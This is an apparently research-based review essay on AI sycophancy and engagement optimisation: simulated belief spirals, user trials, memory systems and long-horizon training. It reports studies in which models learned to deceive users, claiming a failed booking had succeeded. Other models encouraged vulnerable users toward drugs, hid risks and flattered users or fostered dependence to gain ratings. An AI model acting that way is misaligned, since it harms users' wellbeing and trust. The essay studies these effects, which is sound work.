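An impartial chatbot reports danger 40% of the time, whatever a user says about vaccines, so the evidence usually leads her to the truth. Another chatbot never lies but always picks the more agreeable of two facts. If she says vaccines are dangerous, it reports danger whenever at least one fact suggests it, which happens 64% of the time. If she says they are safe, it reports danger only when both facts suggest it, which happens 16% of the time.

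While she is undecided, the chance that the next report supports the false belief that there is danger averages 40%, the same as with the impartial chatbot. But if a run of bad luck makes her 90% sure of danger, she voices that opinion nine times in ten, and that chance rises to 59%. Once she is more than about 71% confident in the falsehood, each reply is more likely to strengthen her mistake than to correct it.

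Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. Half the simulated users spiralled when the chatbot was always sycophantic and free to invent facts. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage than a sycophantic one.

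The researchers then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made spirals less common but did not eliminate them. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic, which left them to judge how far to trust it, did not eliminate spirals either. Warned users quickly noticed when a chatbot agreed with them nearly all the time, and were more at risk from one that flattered them half the time or less. When the researchers combined the two remedies, spirals still became more common as sycophancy increased, because a biased selection of true facts is harder to detect than made-up claims.

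The chatbot in this model looks only one reply ahead and supports whichever opinion the user has just expressed, so it would confirm a true belief as readily as a false one. The spiral comes from the user, because each reply affects what she says next. A system with the shortest possible horizon can therefore cause a large, lasting change in someone without having any incentive to cause that particular change.

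The model covers only beliefs, so the simulated user has no preferences that could change. Chandra and colleagues note that real cases often involve other things, such as spending excessive time with a chatbot and withdrawing from friends. The simulated user also hears from nobody but the chatbot. The researchers treat her as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but someone who pays less attention to the chatbot, or mentions vaccines to a doctor, might be harder to mislead than a perfect reasoner who trusts every reply.

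Their results are compatible with the convergence Conlon and Schwardmann found. In the simulations, informed users who talked to a mildly sycophantic chatbot moved towards the truth on average, while a few became certain of the falsehood. An experiment that averages over 1,500 people can find that an assistant helps and still miss serious harm to one user in several thousand.

### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

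Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effects of repeated use in a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, because the assistants' answers would differ most on those topics.

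All three assistants ran on the same GPT-4o model. The sycophantic one had instructions to support the user's views, while the challenging one pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning. For the neutral one, a second pass through the model removed any validating language from each reply. None of the assistants remembered earlier conversations, so any effect that built up over the three weeks was a change in the users.

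Each week, participants rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from close friends and family. They still leaned towards friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between people (d = 0.19). In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the sycophantic assistant would have the smaller gap about 55% of the time.

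The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 points compared with 5.70, d = 0.20). This outcome was exploratory, so it needs replication more than the advice result does. The groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with others, in intellectual humility or in how well they felt other people understood them. The sycophantic assistant also did not make people rate themselves more favourably against the average person, although Rathje and colleagues found this effect after brief chats.

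These effects are small compared with how people felt about the assistant itself. In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic assistant scored much higher than a neutral one for making people feel validated and recognising their strengths (d = 0.73). Very little of that carried over into the rest of people's lives during the trial.

The narrower gap appeared early and stayed about the same, whereas an acquired taste for flattery would more likely have grown each week. People did feel increasingly understood by the assistant, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. Measurement ended with the trial, so the results can't show whether the shift would fade once people stopped using the assistant, or how a year of use would affect them.

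Participants self-reported nearly everything the trial measured, including time spent with others. The two assistants also differed more than the products people can choose from. One had instructions to affirm, and the other had its affirming phrases removed, while a commercial assistant probably lies somewhere between them. The trial shows that affirmation can have these effects, but an ordinary assistant's effect could well be smaller.

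### Whom people ask and what they want

Someone can become more inclined to ask an assistant for advice without a change in what they want. A woman who wants sympathy after a bad day may discover that she can get it at once from an assistant, while her sister takes an hour to reach on the phone. She still wants sympathy, as she did before, but now asks the assistant first because she has learned that it responds sooner.

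The trial's results mostly fit this description. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that feeling understood accounted for 59% of the shift in whom people would ask, but greater certainty did not explain it. An earlier survey in the same paper found that people particularly look to those close to them for understanding and recognition, so a sycophantic assistant supplied something they already valued.

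The drop in social satisfaction comes closer to Russell's worry, though the changes here are in people's standards and expectations rather than in what they want. People in the sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives, and the statistical analysis linked this narrower gap to their lower satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding raises people's standards for human relationships. In another of their experiments, with 592 people, one conversation with a sycophantic assistant led participants to expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt less need to talk the matter through further (d = 0.26).

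People also like flattery right away, without weeks of exposure, and bias exploitation depends on such immediate preferences. Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 new participants a three-turn chat with each type of assistant, without labels, and asked which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that one sycophantic exchange raised people's stated willingness to return by about 13%, compared with a non-sycophantic one.

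People seem to mind when an assistant withholds the usual validation, but they don't necessarily want more of it than current products give. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the objective assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the two sycophantic versions above the default. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

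People's behaviour can be better evidence than their own accounts of themselves. In *LLMs as Oracles* (September 2026), Cheng, Lam and colleagues re-analysed 95,405 messages from the three-week trial and counted requests that treated the assistant as an oracle, asking it to interpret a situation, pass judgement, make a decision or write a personal message for the user. Someone who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" wants a verdict, whereas someone who asks what might make criticism fair is still forming their own judgement.

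Such requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic assistant, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. Since the share was about as high with the challenging assistant as with the sycophantic one, flattery can't be the whole explanation. Both assistants took a position on what the user said, which may have led people to ask for more verdicts.

Oracle-style requests also became more common over the three weeks in the sycophantic group (r = 0.62, p = 0.03). The increases in the other two groups were not statistically significant, but a direct comparison found no significant difference between the three trends (p = 0.990). The study therefore doesn't show that flattery gradually made people more dependent. People may have made more of these requests because they got used to having an assistant.

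The same researchers examined years of chat histories donated by 52 people who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. In their personal questions, the odds that a message asked for a verdict, a decision or ready-made wording rose by about 40% a year. The increase can't be attributed to sycophancy, because the models also changed over those years and nobody assigned these users to a more or less flattering assistant.

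The donors' reactions show why neither surveys nor usage records can establish what people want. Only 12 of the 52 had correctly named the way they most often used AI. After seeing an analysis of their own messages, 23 said they used AI more than they would like. A company that looked only at those 23 people's usage could easily mistake it for a preference.

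## What memory of past conversations adds

The assistants in the three-week trial kept no memory of earlier conversations. Most commercial chatbots can now carry details about a user from one conversation into the next, which makes them look more like Russell's feed with its record of past clicks. This memory gives the assistant information about the user's past when it answers. But training creates an incentive to change the user only if it rewards answers for their effects on later conversations, and a product can have memory without being trained that way.

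### Information without credit

A typical memory system saves short notes from each conversation, such as "prefers blunt feedback". When the user returns, it inserts the notes that seem relevant into the prompt, ahead of the new question. In the terms used for the news feed, the notes become part of the state but don't change the reward.

In the training that OpenAI describes for ChatGPT, each response is rated on its own, so the user's next conversation has no effect on training. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), points out that a model doesn't encounter a particular user's information during training and adapts to it only when answering. Even if a company included notes about users in its training prompts, each rating would still cover one response. The assistant would learn which answers score best with a given kind of user, but not which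 answers change users so that they give higher scores later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 1.0 today. A second answer scores 0.9 but gives the user a taste for praise that will add 0.5 to next week's score. Training that rates one answer at a time favours the candid answer, whether or not the prompt contains notes about the user. The second answer wins only if training also counts next week's gain, which raises its score to 1.4.

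If an answer makes a user like praise more, the company may still receive the higher rating that user gives next week, but training will credit it to next week's answer. If many users have come to like praise, their ratings will make praise more common, but training won't reward any answer for having created that preference.

A system rewarded over many sessions could gain from a change in a user's tastes even without memory, because the user brings the new tastes to every later session. Memory would make such a system more effective. The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained needed a record of clicks to identify left-wing users before it began to polarise them.

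### How memory can feed flattery back

Memory can make flattery worse even if the assistant isn't rewarded for what happens in later sessions. An assistant with a note that a user prides herself on her honesty can praise her for being honest. It can also repeat back to her a view that its earlier flattery helped to form. Suppose she complains that her colleagues undervalue her, the assistant agrees, and the memory system stores "colleagues undervalue her work". A month later, she asks if she should apologise for missing a deadline. The assistant reads the note and may tell her that her colleagues were being unfair again, and the system then stores another note like the first.

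This loop requires no plan, like the spiral that Chandra and colleagues simulated, but memory removes one of the things that slowed that spiral. Their truthful but agreeable chatbot catered to whatever the simulated user had just said, so while she was undecided about vaccines, only 40% of its reports pointed towards danger. If it catered to a stored note that she thinks vaccines are dangerous, 64% of its reports would point that way, whatever she said now. Each reply would then be more likely to mislead her than to correct her, even if she had become undecided again.

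### Agreement with and without a profile

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how real conversation histories affect agreement. They had 38 US college students use the study's chatbot for everyday queries for two weeks, and the students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

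Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversations in the prompt, or with a memory profile distilled from those conversations. The changes below are in percentage points:

| | Sycophantic with no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
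| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user in under a third of cases without a profile and in about three quarters with one. GPT 5.1, the newest of the OpenAI models tested, showed no clear change. The Llama results are less reliable, because long contexts sometimes made that model produce gibberish and the researchers had to exclude 38% of the students' histories.

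Knowledge of the user may not have caused most of these increases. Conversations unrelated to the student, from a public dataset of factual and writing tasks, raised agreement by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. How accurately the model could describe the student's personality made no significant difference for the two models that the researchers checked. The prompt containing the memory profile also told the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information.

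Political answers showed clearer signs of tailoring. The students rated how closely two models' policy explanations matched their own views, with and without the students' conversations in the prompt. Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average, but when the model could infer a student's politics very accurately, the match improved by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

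The personalisation experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta also points to tailoring. They used 3,298 messages, each written to draw unwarranted agreement from a model talking to a particular invented person. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. Agreement rose in all 14, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect.

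The profile's effect fell from 6.97 points to 3.87 when about 32,000 tokens of unrelated science, maths and coding came between the profile and the question. That technical text alone lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, whereas Jain and colleagues had found that unrelated text raised it for some models. Personal conversation raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when it came from a different invented person. Because the researchers wrote each message with its matching person in mind, the 6.97 points measure how models respond under pressure, not how memory affects an ordinary user's conversations.

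### What the notes leave out

Unlike those two experiments, *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial memory products: Mem0, MemOS and Zep. The researchers simulated conversations in which a user voiced a misconception or defended a dubious moral rule, then asked a model a related question. They measured sycophancy by how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's wrong answer.

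On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the full transcript of the earlier conversation. It switched 18.1% of the time with notes from Zep, 34.3% with notes from MemOS and 41.2% with notes from Mem0. The notes had much less effect on questions about science and medicine, where the rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. One reason may be that a model can read a note about someone's moral rule as the standard that person wants applied, but is unlikely to read a note about a scientific mistake that way.

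A few notes did more damage than the whole conversation, and Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the difference to extraction, the step that turns a conversation into notes. The systems tend to keep what the user said and drop the assistant's replies, so a note can preserve a misconception without its correction. The wording around the notes also contributes. When the researchers introduced the full transcript in the prompt as a set of memories, sycophancy on moral questions was 21.4%, compared with 12.6% for the same transcript with minimal framing.

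The same researchers varied how the earlier conversation had gone, which makes this the closest available test of the feedback loop. On moral questions, the later rates of sycophancy were:

| Earlier conversation | Full transcript | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant supported the user's wrong view | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| Assistant criticised it, user held firm | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
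| Assistant criticised it, user gave way | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

With Zep and MemOS, an assistant that had flattered the user once was more likely to do so again. With Mem0, the assistant's earlier attitude made almost no difference unless the user changed their mind, and then the rate of flattery fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Flattery could still start the loop with a system like Mem0, because users who are told they are right have less reason to change their minds. But language models simulated the users, with reactions fixed in advance, so the experiment covers only the assistant's half of the loop.

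Better notes weaken the effect. Getting Mem0 to record the assistant's side of the conversation cut its sycophancy rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 20.3%. Replacing the notes with a short summary of both sides reduced it to 12.8%. Neither change made the system worse at recalling facts about the user. A memory system pulls the model towards whatever the user believed, so it also helps when the user is right. After conversations with a user whose view was correct, models that had been wrong on a moral question switched to the right answer 72–87% of the time.

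Extraction can't explain all of the sycophancy, though. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems on factual questions where the user's history suggested a wrong answer. For the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sycophancy rose from 18.7% without memory to between 32.0% and 42.7% with it. Giving the model the full transcript raised it to 32.7%, so in this test a complete record was as harmful as some of the notes. In an analysis of three systems running on a smaller model, 61–62% of errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory, which means the model had the information it needed but used it badly.

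Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *OP-Bench*. They measured how much attention weight models gave each part of the prompt. After adjusting for length, retrieved memories got more than twice as much as the user's question. The memory systems also retrieved memories that were irrelevant to the question, apparently because they are built to always return something. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what determines an answer, but the answers changed as well. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance to a user's factual errors, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 45 with it.

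When Xiang and colleagues instructed models to use memory only where appropriate, the models handled conflicts between memory and evidence better. However, their performance fell by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the user wanted personalisation.

### When personal details make a model firmer

Some results point in the opposite direction. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models a description of an invented user's age, education, personality and similar traits. An AI judge then compared each reply with one written without the description. If the description made no difference, the judge would rate the personalised reply higher half the time on any given quality.

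On requests for personal advice, the judge found the personalised reply more emotionally validating 66% of the time, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem only 27% of the time. The personalised replies were warmer but also challenged the user more, often by pointing to the user's own traits. The description had no consistent effect on whom the models blamed in moral disputes, and it didn't systematically increase sycophancy on factual questions.

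Debates produced the opposite result. When the user agreed or disagreed with a position the model had taken, the personalised reply was more open to the user's view 70% of the time. In longer, ten-round debates, however, a description of the opponent did not make the model abandon its position significantly more often. Only rebuttals that drew on the opponent's supposed personal experience had that effect.

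The studies may disagree partly because their assistants remembered different kinds of information. Kelley and Riedl used random descriptions that contained traits but no opinion on the question. The notes in the memory benchmarks often contained the mistake that the question was testing. A model can use a note that someone is anxious when giving advice, but a note that someone thinks antibiotics cure colds gives it an answer to agree with.

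After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI wrote that user memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. In later experiments, memory also worsened sycophancy in some cases, and the size of the effect depended heavily on the model, the memory system and the question.

### Five days of personalised advice

Akbulut and colleagues studied the people using a chatbot, whereas the experiments above measured only chatbots' answers. In their trial, 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions. Another's received a profile based on a long survey participants had filled in beforehand. The control group's chatbot was given no information about them.

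Participants rated both personalised chatbots as much more tailored to them (d = 0.67 for memory and 0.79 for the survey). Personalisation changed little else. Participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot with each session (d = 0.19 per session) and found it more competent (0.15) and more useful (0.12), at about the same rate. Over the five days, closeness rose by about 0.6 points, while the memory and control groups differed by an average of 0.025 points.

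The researchers conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation for most outcomes. However, the trial was better designed to test personalisation, which it assigned at random, than repeated exposure, since all participants had five sessions. Some of the change over time could come from participants getting used to the study.

The number of personal details in people's messages to the chatbot grew faster in the memory group than in the control group (d = 0.08 per session), although participants did not describe their conversations as more intimate. This matters for the feedback loop because more disclosure gives a memory system more to store. The memory group was less inclined than the control group to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable (d = −0.23), which does not fit well with the idea that memory quickly makes people dependent.

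After the five days, participants in the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those in the survey group did not. The survey group was also more comfortable asking experts than the control group was (d = 0.29). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that relies on a questionnaire feels more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. This was one short trial of one form of personalisation, but it suggests that how an assistant gets information about a user can matter as much as how much information it has.

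The trial neither varied nor measured sycophancy, so it can't show what happens when an assistant both remembers people and flatters them. No published trial seems to have tested that combination.

### Whether assistants know what people want now

A system that steered each person's wants individually would have to recognise those wants and notice when they changed. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *HorizonBench*. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, whose preferences sometimes changed after a life event. One user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, after which she prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but not the change in preference. The model must then pick the reply that suits her now from five options, one of which often matches her old preference.

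The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because the researchers kept only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, had all got wrong without the history. The pattern of errors is more informative. If wrong answers were spread evenly across the four wrong options, the outdated preference would account for 25% of them. It accounted for 29.2% on average and more than 25% in every model, which suggests a small but consistent bias towards old preferences.

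Newer models have the same difficulty. On 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations. The models scored 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. In a check on 60 questions, most human annotators picked the intended new preference 87% of the time after reading about the life event and the old preference, so people could usually infer the change.

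This makes finely tailored steering by current assistants less likely, since they often fail to detect changes in what a person wants. It is weaker evidence against cruder influence, which doesn't require understanding people. The feed in Russell's warning represents a person only as a list of clicks, and a habit such as constant praise could change many people in the same direction. The benchmark also tests what a model can work out from text, but training with the right rewards could favour a strategy that the model couldn't describe.

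A more immediate risk is that an assistant with memory will keep acting on preferences the user no longer has. To set up their simulation, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate their preferences before and after an event they had planned. After 17.5% of these events, between two and five of six related preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Preferences therefore change often enough that an assistant relying on old notes can misjudge what a user wants.

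Some memory systems make a model more likely to follow a user's outdated preferences than it would be with the full conversation. In Xiang and colleagues' benchmark, when a user's preference had changed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the old one 16.3% of the time with the full transcript, 41.4% with the memory system Mem0, and 48.6% with another, LightMem.

An assistant that follows an old preference may only annoy the user, as when it keeps suggesting steak recipes to a new vegetarian. But it influences the user if it slows a change that would otherwise have happened, as could happen to Charlie, the therapy chatbot's user in Carroll and colleagues' example. The vegetarian knows she has changed and can correct the assistant in one sentence. Someone who is only beginning to doubt an old opinion may not mention the doubt, and would then keep getting answers written for a person who still holds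 that opinion. Nobody has yet measured whether outdated notes slow such changes in real users.

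## What training over longer horizons would add

Memory alone doesn't reward an assistant for changing its users, but a longer training horizon could. Researchers disagree about whether lengthening the horizon always brings assistants closer to the feed in Russell's warning. Carroll and colleagues point out that some researchers recommend short horizons as protection against unwanted influence, while others describe cases where even the shortest horizon rewards influence, or where a longer one stops rewarding it. They explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

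### Three effects of a longer horizon

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. Teaching someone a complex idea takes many steps, and changing what they want may too. If a plan takes ten steps, a system with a horizon of five can't complete it during training, so it can't learn that the plan leads to reward. Quick kinds of influence, such as flattery, are possible at any horizon.

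A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile. While a system is changing someone, it gives up reward it could have earned in other ways, and a short horizon may end before it makes up the loss. The system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist could do so in one step, but it took until the third step for its total reward to exceed what it would have earned without influencing him.

However, a longer horizon can also discourage influence that reduces later engagement. In another example from the same paper, clickbait gets more engagement than an ordinary item at first, but the user then becomes disillusioned with the recommendations and engages less with later items. A feed optimized only one step ahead shows clickbait every time, while one optimized over a longer horizon avoids it because the lost engagement counts against it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer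 horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Training over longer horizons discourages a harm only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. A disillusioned viewer watches less, so a system that maximises watch time over a long horizon is rewarded for not disillusioning people. But if someone neglects their friends to watch more, the harm comes with a higher reward, and extending the horizon won't discourage it.

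### When a long horizon guarantees an incentive

Carroll and colleagues prove that in one simple setting, a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive. The theorem applies to systems that maximise real-time reward, as feeds do, and has these conditions:

- The person has only two possible cognitive states, an original one and an influenced one, and starts in the original one.
- The number of possible situations is finite, and every action has a predictable result.
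- One particular action moves the person into the influenced state. The system can reach a situation where it can take that action, and nothing moves the person back.
- After the change, the system can earn a higher average reward per step than it could by leaving the person unchanged forever.

The proof relies on the system losing points once, when it changes the person, and gaining points at every later step. If the change loses 50 points and then adds 2 points per step, the system makes up the loss after 25 more steps. A larger loss only delays that point.

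Real people don't fit these conditions neatly. They have many possible states of mind, and an acquired taste can fade, so a system might have to keep giving up reward to maintain it. The theorem doesn't even cover Bob, because he goes back to hating conspiracy theories when the system stops showing them. It also assumes that rewards aren't discounted, and a low enough discount factor could keep the change from being worthwhile at any horizon.

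### Candour, flattery and dependence over several sessions

An invented example shows how the three effects can combine. Suppose a company trains an assistant to maximise a user's total ratings over H sessions, and the assistant must keep to one of three styles throughout. Candour earns a rating of 0.8 in every session. Flattery earns 1.0 in the first session but only 0.6 in each later one, because the user trusts the assistant less. Cultivating dependence, for example by discouraging the user from making decisions alone, earns 0.5 in each of the first two sessions and 1.0 in every session after that.

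| Sessions counted (H) | Candour | Flattery | Cultivating dependence | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Flattery |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Candour and flattery tie |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | Candour |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | Candour |
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | Candour and dependence tie |
| 6 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Cultivating dependence |
| 10 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 9.0 | Cultivating dependence |

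Extending the training horizon from one session to three would stop rewarding flattery, but a horizon of six or more sessions would favour an assistant that makes people dependent. Compared with candour, cultivating dependence scores 0.3 points lower in each of the first two sessions and 0.2 points higher in each session after that, so the totals are equal after five sessions. A company that saw the improvement at three sessions might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that an even longer horizon would be better.

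The discount factor γ has a similar effect. If the sessions go on indefinitely, flattery earns the highest discounted return when γ is below 0.5, candour does between 0.5 and about 0.77, and cultivating dependence does above that.

These results depend on the numbers chosen. If dependent users never gave ratings above 0.8, cultivating dependence would never overtake candour. Flattery may also not lose its appeal as quickly as the example assumes. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt more and more understood by the sycophantic assistant. If ratings followed the same pattern, a horizon of a few weeks would do little to discourage flattery. An assistant that could switch styles might also do best by being candid until the last session and then flattering the user, since there would be no later session in which to lose trust.

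### Chai's engaging chatbots

No company appears to have published results for an assistant trained to maximise a measure of its users' behaviour over several weeks. The earliest large experiment with a related goal came from Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes using records of real conversations to train reward models that predicted how users would react to a message. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score.

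The researchers compared three reward models. One predicted whether the user would carry on the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. Each was tested on a separate group of new users for 30 days. The changes below are relative to a chatbot without a reward model, and retention means the share of users who chatted on the 30th day after their first conversation:

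| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most was also the least effective at bringing users back, so a company that wants loyal users can't assume that longer conversations will produce them.

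Chai measured retention but did not train on it directly. The reward models predicted at most a couple of messages ahead, so the 30.3% gain doesn't show that a chatbot learned a month-long strategy. It also doesn't show that users' wants changed. The gain grew over the month, but this would also happen if the chatbot were better company and lost slightly fewer users each day. The researchers did use retention to compare reward models. Similarly, OpenAI later considered return visits when choosing a version of GPT-4o.

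### Targeting the users who reward harmful advice

A model can learn much worse behaviour than flattery from conversations of at most two turns if users reward that behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, and each conversation lasted one or two turns.

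In the therapy conversations, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and some gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users gave such feedback, the model learned to encourage them and still gave the others appropriate advice. It recognised the users who would reward encouragement from background information that portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In a further test, it could still single them out when the background didn't call them gullible.

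This targeting is bias exploitation, because the vulnerable users already liked encouragement. It shows how a bias that few people share can become dangerous to them when the model has information about its user, which a commercial assistant's memory might supply. Paid raters are harder to target this way, since the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

The two-turn conversations came closer to preference modification. In one kind, the user asked a chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that it had made the booking. When the researchers used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lies stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead. For example, it might ask whether they really wanted to go to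 New York in this weather. Users who no longer want a ticket won't penalize the assistant for failing to book it, so the model benefited from changing what they wanted, though only about a single trip.

In another kind of conversation, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, because persuading the user to try it led to better ratings a turn later. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic and that none of their experiments used real people. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give feedback like this.

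Standard safety measures worked poorly. Mixing safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when that data made up 75% of the total. The added data did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

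The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. That is plausible, but the experiment also shows that training over a longer horizon can fail to produce the behaviour it rewards.

### Meta's "love" reactions

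In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used real users' feedback to train a reward model. It predicted whether a message from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji, which the company calls a love reaction. They chose this signal partly because it correlated with retention. New users whose rate of love reactions was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in the rate of thumbs-up ratings went with 5% higher odds.

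They then trained two versions of a Llama model with rewards for love reactions, helpfulness and safety, giving love reactions more weight in one version than in the other, and tested both on real users. Compared with a model trained without the love-reaction reward, the lower-weight version received 9.7% more love reactions and the higher-weight version received 28% more. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively, and both also scored worse on safety. The models' tone became more cheerful, and love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

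The models also learned to say goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the more heavily optimised version, which sometimes said goodbye at every turn even though the user kept replying.

A company that wants people to come back has little reason to want this, but training credited each reply only with the immediate reaction to it. Love reactions correlate with retention, but that doesn't make the training look further ahead. The correlation may exist because people who already like the chatbot both give more love reactions and come back more often. If so, an assistant could earn more love reactions without bringing anyone back. The A/B test measured love reactions, so it can't show whether this is the case. Han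 and colleagues found that retention itself can be much harder to predict from a model's responses, but they list it among the signals they want to explore.

### Longer horizons in 2026

By 2026, researchers were training assistants on whole conversations. In *MIMESIS* (2026), an assistant talks to a simulated user over many turns, and training adjusts each of its replies using rewards for how it performs the task. An early reply can therefore be rewarded for something that happens later in the same conversation. But the simulator doesn't learn from the conversations, so the assistant can't get more reward in the next conversation by changing the simulated user's tastes in this one.

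Training can also cover several sessions without rewarding an assistant for how later ones go. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) trains assistants to write notes at the end of a session for use in later ones. An AI judge rewards notes that include every preference the user insisted on and don't invent any. The notes may affect the next session, but the reward doesn't depend on how that session goes.

*SAGE* (2026) describes a chatbot whose prompt is selected by how many users return, while the model's weights stay the same. Software looks for recurring failures in conversations with real users and proposes up to three revised prompts. Each candidate must pass a clinical review and automated checks for safety and sycophancy. The company then tests the remaining candidates on users for about 48 hours and compares how many users come back the next day. If any candidate beats the current prompt, the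 one with the largest gain replaces it, and the cycle repeats.

These checks can remove prompts that cause obvious flattery. But selection by return visits can still reward a new dependence on the chatbot, as with OpenAI's choice of a GPT-4o version, and here the selection repeats in every cycle.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) criticises Meta's method for relying on one yes-or-no reaction. Its own method separately predicts a set of user behaviours at several horizons, so developers can see which behaviours are producing a high score and penalise the ones they don't want. This makes tricks such as constant goodbyes easier to catch. Developers still have to decide whether, for example, a return visit the next day is a good or bad sign.

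### Keeping training short-sighted

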